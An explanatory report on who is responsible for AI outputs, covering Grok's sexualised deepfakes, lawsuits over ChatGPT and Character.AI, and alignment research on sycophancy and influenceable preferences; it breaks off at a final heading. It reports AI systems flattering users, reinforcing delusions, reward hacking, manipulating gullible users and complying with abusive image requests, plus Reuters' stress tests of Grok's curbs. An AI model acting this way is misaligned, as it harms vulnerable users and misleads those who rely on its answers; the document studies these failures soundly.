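A text or image generator produces nothing until somebody asks, so its operator can argue that the person who asks is the author, just as the person who dictates a letter is its author rather than the typist. X took roughly this position in early January 2026, while people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of others. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as a person who uploads it.

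Whether asking for an output is like dictating it depends on how much of the content the person asking supplies. A typist adds nothing of substance to a dictated letter, but a ghostwriter who agrees to write something cruel about a client's neighbour has to come up with the cruel remarks. Both clients may be to blame for what they started, but only the one who dictated composed the text.

### Tay, which often did repeat its users

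The dictation argument fits Microsoft's Tay better than almost any later chatbot. Microsoft released Tay, which wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew it within a day. By then it had posted about 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or insulted women and minorities. Many of the worst repeated users' words, because Tay would repeat a sentence if told to, and a group of users discovered this and fed it racist slogans. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the software.

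Lee could also point to a comparison. Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where some 40 million people used it without a comparable scandal. If similar software behaves well with one group of users and badly with another, part of the difference probably lies in the users. (The comparison is loose, because the two chatbots weren't identical and China's internet is heavily censored.)

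Microsoft still decided that Tay would repeat sentences on command and post them publicly on Twitter under its own name. It let strangers' messages influence a public account with nobody checking the results. It had also prepared safe stock answers on some sensitive subjects, as Ars Technica noticed at the time, so it could restrict what Tay wrote and had done so selectively. Some offensive tweets weren't copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. The user had asked an ordinary question and was in no sense the answer's author.

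Lee wrote that Microsoft took full responsibility for failing to foresee the possibility, and he didn't use the users' part in this as an excuse.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok also has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that the account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

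The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images, judged about 65% of them sexualised, and estimated that there were just over 3 million sexualised images in total. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall, though chance could move an estimate based on so few images by about a fifth in either direction. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined prompts or original photographs or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its total may include images that their subjects had agreed to.

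Musk said that Grok made images only at users' request and that he was not aware of any "naked underage images", according to Deccan Herald. Both statements could be true without answering the complaint, which was mostly about images of people in underwear and swimwear. Grok was already refusing some requests. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it typically refused to produce nudity but complied with requests to show the people in photographs in revealing clothes.

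On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who pay for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said nobody would be able to get the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

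For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the new rules by giving Grok a series of prompts and telling it that the people pictured had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

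Governments reacted quickly, but their investigations have moved slowly. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans or took legal action. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general questioned xAI about how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, according to tech360.tv. The British regulator Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation in January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

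### The same request to different systems

Reuters gave Grok's competitors the same requests it gave Grok, and they refused. If one system meets a request and another refuses it, the difference in output must come from the systems. The reasoning is the same as in a test of the input condition, but here the operator's system varies.

| | System refuses | System complies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | No image | No image |
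| Somebody asks | No image | Image |

Musk compared the two rows in the right-hand column and was correct that there is no image without a request. Reuters compared the two columns in the bottom row and found that there is no image without a compliant system either. Because both are necessary, neither the user nor the company can escape blame by pointing out that the other was needed too. Blaming one also doesn't require blaming the other less. A person who asks for a degrading picture of a colleague can be fully at fault, and the company that supplied it can be at fault as well.

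Grok receives more information about a user's purpose than a photo editor does. A photo editor receives mouse movements, which don't show why someone is changing a picture. Grok received a written request and, in the Reuters tests, a statement that the subject objected. A defender of Grok could reply that photo editors and pencils also do what people ask, and that hardly anybody blames the software company when a skilled person fakes an image like this, as people have been able to do for decades. A manufacturer can reasonably leave the decision to its customer when its product has no information to act on, but that excuse is much weaker for a system that already reads every request and refuses some.

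Some people who wanted these images would have found them elsewhere, and some probably came to Grok because it complied. But most of the users who asked Grok for such images would never have made them without a free, easy and public tool. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because videos take more work than pictures, but users' desire for these images can hardly have grown fourteenfold overnight.

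Comparing systems doesn't establish where a company should draw the line, because a cautious competitor may refuse too much, for example by blocking a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue. But other systems' refusals show that a company could build one that declines these prompts, and it is hard to think of a legitimate use that depends on the subject having said no.

### Courts on who wrote the output

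GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in a Munich court because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that the output existed only because somebody had typed a prompt, so the user had produced it and was responsible for any infringement.

The judges rejected this on November 11, 2025. They held OpenAI responsible for the output because the prompts were simple and the lyrics came from training data that OpenAI had selected and its models had memorised. The court also held that the memorised lyrics were unlawful copies even before anyone asked for them. The ruling was open to appeal. The same court used similar reasoning in its later decision on Google's AI Overviews, because the words at issue had not come from the person searching.

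The reasoning in the GEMA case does not extend to someone who pastes in a song and asks for it back. That user has supplied the lyrics, much as Tay's users supplied the slogans. The more of the offending material the request contains, the stronger the case for treating the user as the output's author.

American courts ask a related question because Section 230 protects a service only for information that others provided. The closest rulings concern advertising. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his image to promote fraudulent investments. He argued that Meta's tools had helped determine how the finished advertisements looked. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because there was a factual dispute over whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the content. *Bouck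 v. Meta*, from March 2026, also concerns tools that rewrite what an advertiser submits.

A chatbot goes further than these tools because it can write the whole text, but the material contribution test would not treat every answer alike. If a user types a false statement that a named dentist has no licence and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the falsehood came from the user. The chatbot is the source if the user asks only for a harsh review of the dentist and it invents the missing licence. A user might also write that the dentist "seemed unqualified", which the chatbot turns into a flat assertion that the dentist has no licence. The user then supplied the suspicion, but the chatbot added the factual claim for which the dentist could sue.

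No court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. Companies have had reasons not to seek a ruling. To win, an operator would have to argue that someone else provided the answer, even though it has spent years advertising how well its model writes.

The first major American ruling on harm from a chatbot did not decide whether asking for an output makes the user its author. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. The company's First Amendment defence relied partly on its users' right to receive speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go forward. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output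 was speech. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from a group on Garcia's side, called Conway's decision historic. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed by a free speech organisation, supported taking the First Amendment question to a higher court. Neither a jury nor an appeal court ruled on the merits. In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant. Conway had decided only that the claims could continue, not that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

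If a chatbot's output is speech, someone has to be the speaker. An operator that claims to be the speaker faces the same Section 230 trade-off as a platform that calls its feed its own speech. If the user is the speaker, the operator must explain how people could "say" things they had never thought of and did not know until they read them. Conway's caution at least avoided forcing that choice before anyone had gathered evidence about how the product worked.

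### The "misuse" defence

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan, and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, it was his own "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited use for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

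Those last two points are evidence that a jury would need to weigh. The argument from the terms of use is weaker. OpenAI would not need a rule against discussing self-harm unless it expected some users to discuss it. And a product that people use for personal conversation will attract some who are in despair, whatever its terms.

Two people died and six were injured in a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that the gunman planned the attack over several months with information from ChatGPT. According to CyberScoop, she argues in her complaint that his questions, taken together, gave reason to fear that he had a plan that might involve the university. Her lawyer said that ChatGPT had "befriended" the gunman and endorsed his delusions because engagement brings profit.

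OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Claims Journal (2026). JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* reports that he also said it had given factual responses based on publicly available information and had not encouraged violence. This combines two versions of the mirror claim, that the user chose the questions and that the answers came from the public record. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued more narrowly that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI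 In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI's best point is that a library or a search engine might have answered many of the same questions, while Joshi's is that a library doesn't hold all of them in a single conversation, along with everything else the person has confided. Whether anyone at OpenAI had to act on such a record is a separate question from whether ChatGPT should have kept answering.

### The states' lawsuits

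On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It devotes several pages to sycophancy, which it describes as a feature that makes ChatGPT "optimistically parrot back" what users write to draw them into longer conversations.

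Florida thus treats mirroring as the defect. Elsewhere it makes nearly the opposite accusation, that ChatGPT volunteered information Adam Raine had not asked for. A chatbot could do both, but the two charges need different evidence. To prove the first, the state has to show that ChatGPT agreed when it should have objected. To prove the second, it has to show that ChatGPT introduced something harmful that was not already in the conversation.

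Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The right answer to many questions is yes, so the ratio alone doesn't show how often ChatGPT flattered users. The state also describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Those figures are stronger evidence because Brooks was wrong and had repeatedly asked whether his theory was real, but they cover only one man's conversations.

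Florida also has to show why long conversations would profit OpenAI. A customer who pays a fixed subscription costs the company more with each message, because every answer takes computing power. The state replies that long conversations supply training data and push people towards more expensive plans. It alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed to upgrade to pursue his theory, and that he upgraded immediately.

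On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect.

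Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge against OpenAI is making unfounded claims about safety. The states use sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. This strategy avoids much of the argument about authorship, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements regardless of who wrote a particular ChatGPT answer.

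These are all allegations, and the public rulings in these cases are mostly procedural. A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Neither step decided whether ChatGPT harmed anyone or whether OpenAI would be to blame.

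### What training on approval changes

A chatbot's trained tendency to agree affects how a court decides what the company could foresee, whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much of the fault is the user's.

Harm is usually foreseeable if a company could have expected harm of that general kind, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular tragedy. In its motion in the FSU case, OpenAI concentrates on the particular gunman, whereas a claim about the design concerns whether a chatbot trained to please would sooner or later encourage someone dangerous. Researchers had found in 2023 that people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that on December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to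 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A company that received the letter could hardly call such outputs unforeseeable in later conversations.

The earliest cases, though, predate OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, and the FSU shooting took place on April 17, both before the release began. The update can't have contributed to either, and OpenAI's public admission of the mistake came too late to serve as a warning. The plaintiffs need evidence about earlier versions of GPT-4o, which may also have been sycophantic but which OpenAI did not withdraw for that reason.

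To prove a defect, a plaintiff often has to show that the company could have used a safer design. Research on approval training helps show this, because developers can make a chatbot agree less without any change in its users. That makes it hard to argue that users inevitably cause the flattery they receive. The research doesn't settle whether a court should treat a chatbot as a product, which Conway accepted only provisionally and only for some claims.

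The states want to go further and prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users to keep them talking. In explaining its GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted making a mistake, but not that it intended the flattery. That difference may hardly matter in a negligence claim, because a careless company is liable for side effects it should have noticed. It matters more if a plaintiff accuses the company of deliberate manipulation or asks for punitive damages. Internal documents could help settle whether the flattery was intended. Investigators in a multistate inquiry that became public in June 2026 are seeking records on engagement and sycophantic behaviour, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

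Causation is harder to establish, because approval training explains only some of what a chatbot writes. It could explain why ChatGPT praised a delusion or endorsed a grievance, but not why it answered a factual question correctly, since a chatbot with no tendency to flatter would have given the same answer. Joshi's claim that ChatGPT befriended the gunman therefore depends on approval training, while her claim about the information he obtained needs a different defect, such as a failure to recognise where his questions were heading.

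Even good statistics might not decide an individual case. Suppose a harm affects 2 in 10,000 troubled people who use a careful chatbot and 3 in 10,000 similar people who use a flattering one. The flattery raises the risk by half, which would be alarming in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But two of every three victims who used the flattering chatbot would have been harmed anyway. If nothing else is known about a particular victim, the chance that the flattery made the difference is one in three. The usual civil standard is more likely than not, which would require the risk to more than double. Plaintiffs can also rely on the conversation, where a jury may see a hesitant person become determined in response to what the chatbot wrote.

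Finally, the user may be at fault. Many American states let a jury divide responsibility by percentages, so if it finds that someone misused a chatbot, that might reduce the company's share without removing it. The company has a strong defence when a competent adult deceives its system to obtain something it would otherwise refuse, but a much weaker one when the supposed fault is the vulnerability that made the harm predictable. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to recognise gullible simulated users and treat them worse than others. A company whose product did that to real people couldn't fairly cite their gullibility in its defence.

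Bystanders do not share that fault. Courthouse News describes litigation over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in 2025. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusions and built them into a universe that became his whole life. On that account, Soelberg supplied the first suspicion and the chatbot elaborated on it, but Adams took no part in the conversation. OpenAI can still argue that the killing was Soelberg's own act, and courts are often reluctant to hold anyone liable for another adult's deliberate violence. How far that argument succeeds will depend on whether such violence was foreseeable, and so on what the company knew about its product.

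### When the company blames the machine

Operators have occasionally offered the opposite excuse, that the machine acted by itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline did not grant such requests after travel, and it refused to pay.

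Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

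California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can still argue that the user was at fault.

Both excuses leave the operator out, and they can't both be true of the same output, because if ChatGPT only carries out requests, it didn't act by itself. The choice between them matters more in practice as companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. When an agent does something its user never wanted, the user's request is a poor explanation for it. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight state suits also complain of agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions,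 and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests agents.

Who acts is less clear when an agent does exactly as its user asked. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can enter a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Perplexity argued that the agent had the customer's permission and so stood in the customer's place. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, reasoning that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and the dispute went to the Ninth Circuit. If the agent's visit is legally the customer's act, someone who only wanted to reorder batteries could be held responsible for how Perplexity's software entered the site. If it is Perplexity's act, the company has to defend how it built the agent, even though the customer requested the purchase.

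## If a system should serve its users, what should it follow?

The mirror claim also appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. There, "it gives users what they want" can describe a successful system, but it also accurately describes a chatbot that has learned to win a thumbs-up by flattering people. Users may rate both systems highly, so ratings alone can't distinguish them.

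Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, states that if people engage with things in proportion to the value they get from them, their preferences are consistent, and a system that maximizes engagement is also aligned. Developers who train language models on human comparisons make a similar assumption about approval. When the assumption fails, as with the tempting feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a better optimizer can serve the user worse.

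### Two diagnoses

Suppose a chatbot keeps praising bad business plans. It may be getting poor information or feedback, because users ask leading questions and leave out important facts, or because the raters know nothing about business. The fixes are then clearer requests, clarifying questions and better raters. Or the chatbot may have had all the information it needed, but its training rewarded praise. In that case, the developer has to change the objective.

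OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, gives an example of the first kind, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The request was ambiguous, and a clarifying question would have prevented the damage. The flattering GPT-4o update fits the second diagnosis, since OpenAI fixed it by restoring the previous model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the episode reward hacking, meaning the system exploited the feedback to gain superficial approval.

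A developer can test how the wording of a request and the training reward each affect a chatbot's response to a plan. The developer gives the same plan to one chatbot with a leading request and with a neutral one, then to versions trained on different rewards. Sometimes neutral wording and a different reward will each correct the response, but changing the reward spares users from having to learn neutral phrasing.

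Choosing the wrong fix can waste a lot of effort. If raters like flattery, collecting more of their ratings won't correct that bias. Changing a chatbot's objective also won't supply missing facts, such as a debt the user never mentioned.

### One business plan, four targets

An invented case shows how much a system's response depends on what it follows. Nadia has €30,000 in savings and wants to leave her job to open a coffee kiosk. Her plan assumes 50 customers a day, 25 days a month, and a profit of €2 on each before rent. That comes to €2,500 a month, but the rent is €4,000. She would lose €1,500 a month even without paying herself, and her savings would last 20 months. She would need 80 customers a day to cover the rent. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and writes, "I'm so excited about this. Tell me what's great about it."

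| Target | What the system follows | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nadia's words | A list of the plan's real strengths |
| Revealed preference | Her ratings and return visits | Warm praise, perhaps with a forecast of success |
| Considered preference | What she would want after thinking about it | The strengths, then the problem with the rent |
| Welfare | What would make her life go better | Possibly an attempt to talk her out of it |

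A chatbot that follows the instruction can answer without saying anything false, since the location may be good and the nearest café far away. The main advantage of following the instruction is that Nadia can easily check whether the chatbot did what she asked. The list may be all she needs if she is rehearsing for a meeting with an investor, but it leaves out the most important fact if she is about to resign. The chatbot can't tell from her request which is true.

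Instructions and revealed preference can conflict. If Nadia comes back the next day and asks for harsh criticism, a system that follows instructions will criticise the plan harshly. One trained on her ratings may soften the criticism, because she gave it fewer thumbs-ups when it disagreed with her.

Considered preference seems to suit Nadia best, since most people about to risk their savings would probably want to hear about the rent. But somebody has to find out what she would want, and *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research suggesting that asking can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Nadia might therefore say yes to both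 "Would you like some encouragement?" and "Shall I check this for problems?" People also often value an option more once they have chosen it, so her answer may change after she signs the lease, even if the rent stays the same.

*Constructive Alignment* also treats preferences as layered. Nadia wants praise now, aims to run a profitable kiosk, may see herself as someone who works for nobody, and holds more general values such as security. Thinking harder won't necessarily make these layers agree.

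Welfare raises the hardest questions. If her welfare depends mainly on money, the chatbot should discourage her. If it includes having tried something she would regret missing, perhaps the chatbot shouldn't. A system that aimed only at her welfare might also exaggerate the risks if doing so would save her €30,000 and telling the truth would not.

### When the system can change what people want

All four targets become harder to apply when the system's replies affect what Nadia wants. After a month of daily praise, she may sincerely want a chatbot that believes in her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal way to analyse such cases.

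They start from a standard model of decisions called a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system finds the world in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. It tries to make the total reward as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. An action can change θ as well as the world. The total becomes

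R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

where R_θ is the reward as judged by someone in cognitive state θ. The formula is incomplete until the designer decides which θ judges each step. If some course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. The ordinary Bob never wants to see it, even if he were to become a believer, and scores each showing at −100. The converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing, and scores each showing at +100.

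Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and each step is scored by Bob's judgment at the time. Over three steps, showing him the material earns −100, then +100, then +100. The total of 100 beats doing nothing, so the best strategy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement implicitly maximize this kind of total, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

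They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mostly in whose judgment counts.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It can pay to convert him even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
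| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and may still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often the only permitted course is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
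| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every cognitive state the person could reach must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

A system judged by its user's initial preferences gains nothing from making the user easier to please. This works for Bob if the system learns his preferences while he is his ordinary self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system's best strategy is to keep him one, and to push him back if he later begins to doubt. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will still want the conspiracies when he is asked about his preferences again.

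A system that follows a user's initial preferences can also change him in a way he will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he does, he dislikes the life and scores every step at −10. A system that follows his original ambition would still keep encouraging him. The natural-shifts target has the same result, since without the assistant he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

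Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, that a system judged in real time gains more reward by causing the change if the change raises the long-run average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. A short horizon can prevent this because it leaves too little time to make up the reward lost at first. But it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users distrust the recommendations later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

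RLHF most resembles the final-reward target, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. The system can therefore gain by persuading the rater through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. In this framework, sycophancy is a way of influencing the rater.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. Bob's case doesn't show how often a real recommender would face a similar one, and these targets match actual training methods only under simplifying assumptions. Still, one counterexample refutes the idea that a system is safe as long as it maximizes what its users want.

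The mathematics alone isn't enough to identify bad influence, either. If the same numbers described a system that introduces Bob to opera, which he finds tedious at first and then loves, many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own alternative stories and conclude that it may be impossible to determine the right target from the formal structure. They remain cautiously optimistic because people without any such theory still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

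*Constructive Alignment* builds on this framework and proposes that developers govern how preferences develop instead of picking one set to satisfy. A person's values should stay coherent, rest on good evidence and have that person's endorsement on reflection, and the system should not be manipulative. The paper points out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. But parents and voters have some control over schools, and it is less obvious who would have similar control over a chatbot.

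### How hard it is to steer a system

An operator could answer that users can correct a system themselves by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali's model estimates what this would take. It adapts Kleinberg and colleagues' model so that the user deliberately decides whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm observes these decisions and recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

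Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 4. If the user always accepts both, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will offer only the tempting one. The algorithm will offer the rewarding video only if the user accepts the tempting one less than 40% of the time, so that it yields fewer than 4 minutes per offer. With each refusal, the user gives up whatever enjoyment the tempting video would have brought, in return for better recommendations later.

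Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective. Standing out is harder when other users really do prefer the tempting videos. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, greatly shortens the horizon because it lets users express disinterest without leaving.

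The model applies to chatbots too. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that prolongs conversations and delays progress. In the model's terms, Nadia would have to close the chatbot whenever it flattered her, even when she still needed help with her spreadsheet. The theorems assume that idealised users commit to a strategy and that the algorithm responds perfectly, so they don't measure how long the horizon is for real people.

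*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension meant to reduce this burden. The extension, also called Compass, works on YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. A user might ask for more scientific fun facts and fewer video game clips. As the user scrolls, Compass asks about videos it can't classify, suggests new preferences based on what the user watches or dislikes, and shows summaries of recent viewing. It then inserts and removes videos. It also sends YouTube simulated viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own system learns the user's stated preferences.

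In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some used Compass and the others used a version in which they had to state preferences and update the feed on their own initiative.

| | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Average number of times each user refined their preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |

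Participants in the comparison group tended to forget that the controls existed, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well. This suggests that an operator can't assume users are content just because they leave the settings alone. The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use, so the extra questions don't seem to have spoiled casual browsing.

With so few participants, the exact percentages could change a lot in a larger trial. Even in the better feed, people did not want about half the videos. And because Compass suggests preferences as well as recording them, it may have helped form some of the preferences it measured. Barua and colleagues would probably accept this, since they define a reflective preference as one that emerges through such a process.

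### What operators have promised

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The rules are now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes it as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though it can take a side if they ask.

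OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses the choice between Nadia's four targets almost directly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against models that follow instructions only literally or optimize for "immediate approval", and also against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

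The passage seems to call for telling Nadia the strengths she asked about, warning her plainly about the rent, and then helping with the kiosk if she still wants to go ahead. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, likes much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Nadia's case is fairly easy because the warning takes one sentence. It would be harder if she had written, "Everyone I know has already criticised this, so please don't."

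OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial" time on the site. This wording leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Users may rely on Claude for things like code they can't write, but it matters whether they would endorse this reliance if they reflected on it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping the person find other sources. Mowshowitz contrasts the two documents' methods, saying that OpenAI sets rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. On dependence, though, Anthropic's standard is what the user would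 think after reflection, which is much the same as the standard in OpenAI's passage on regret.

Neither company's models fully follow its rules. In OpenAI's published tests, its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates with the Spec in the mid-to-high 80s percent. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. People may badly want agreement on these subjects, and there is often no fact to check.

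### Rules and the mirror claim

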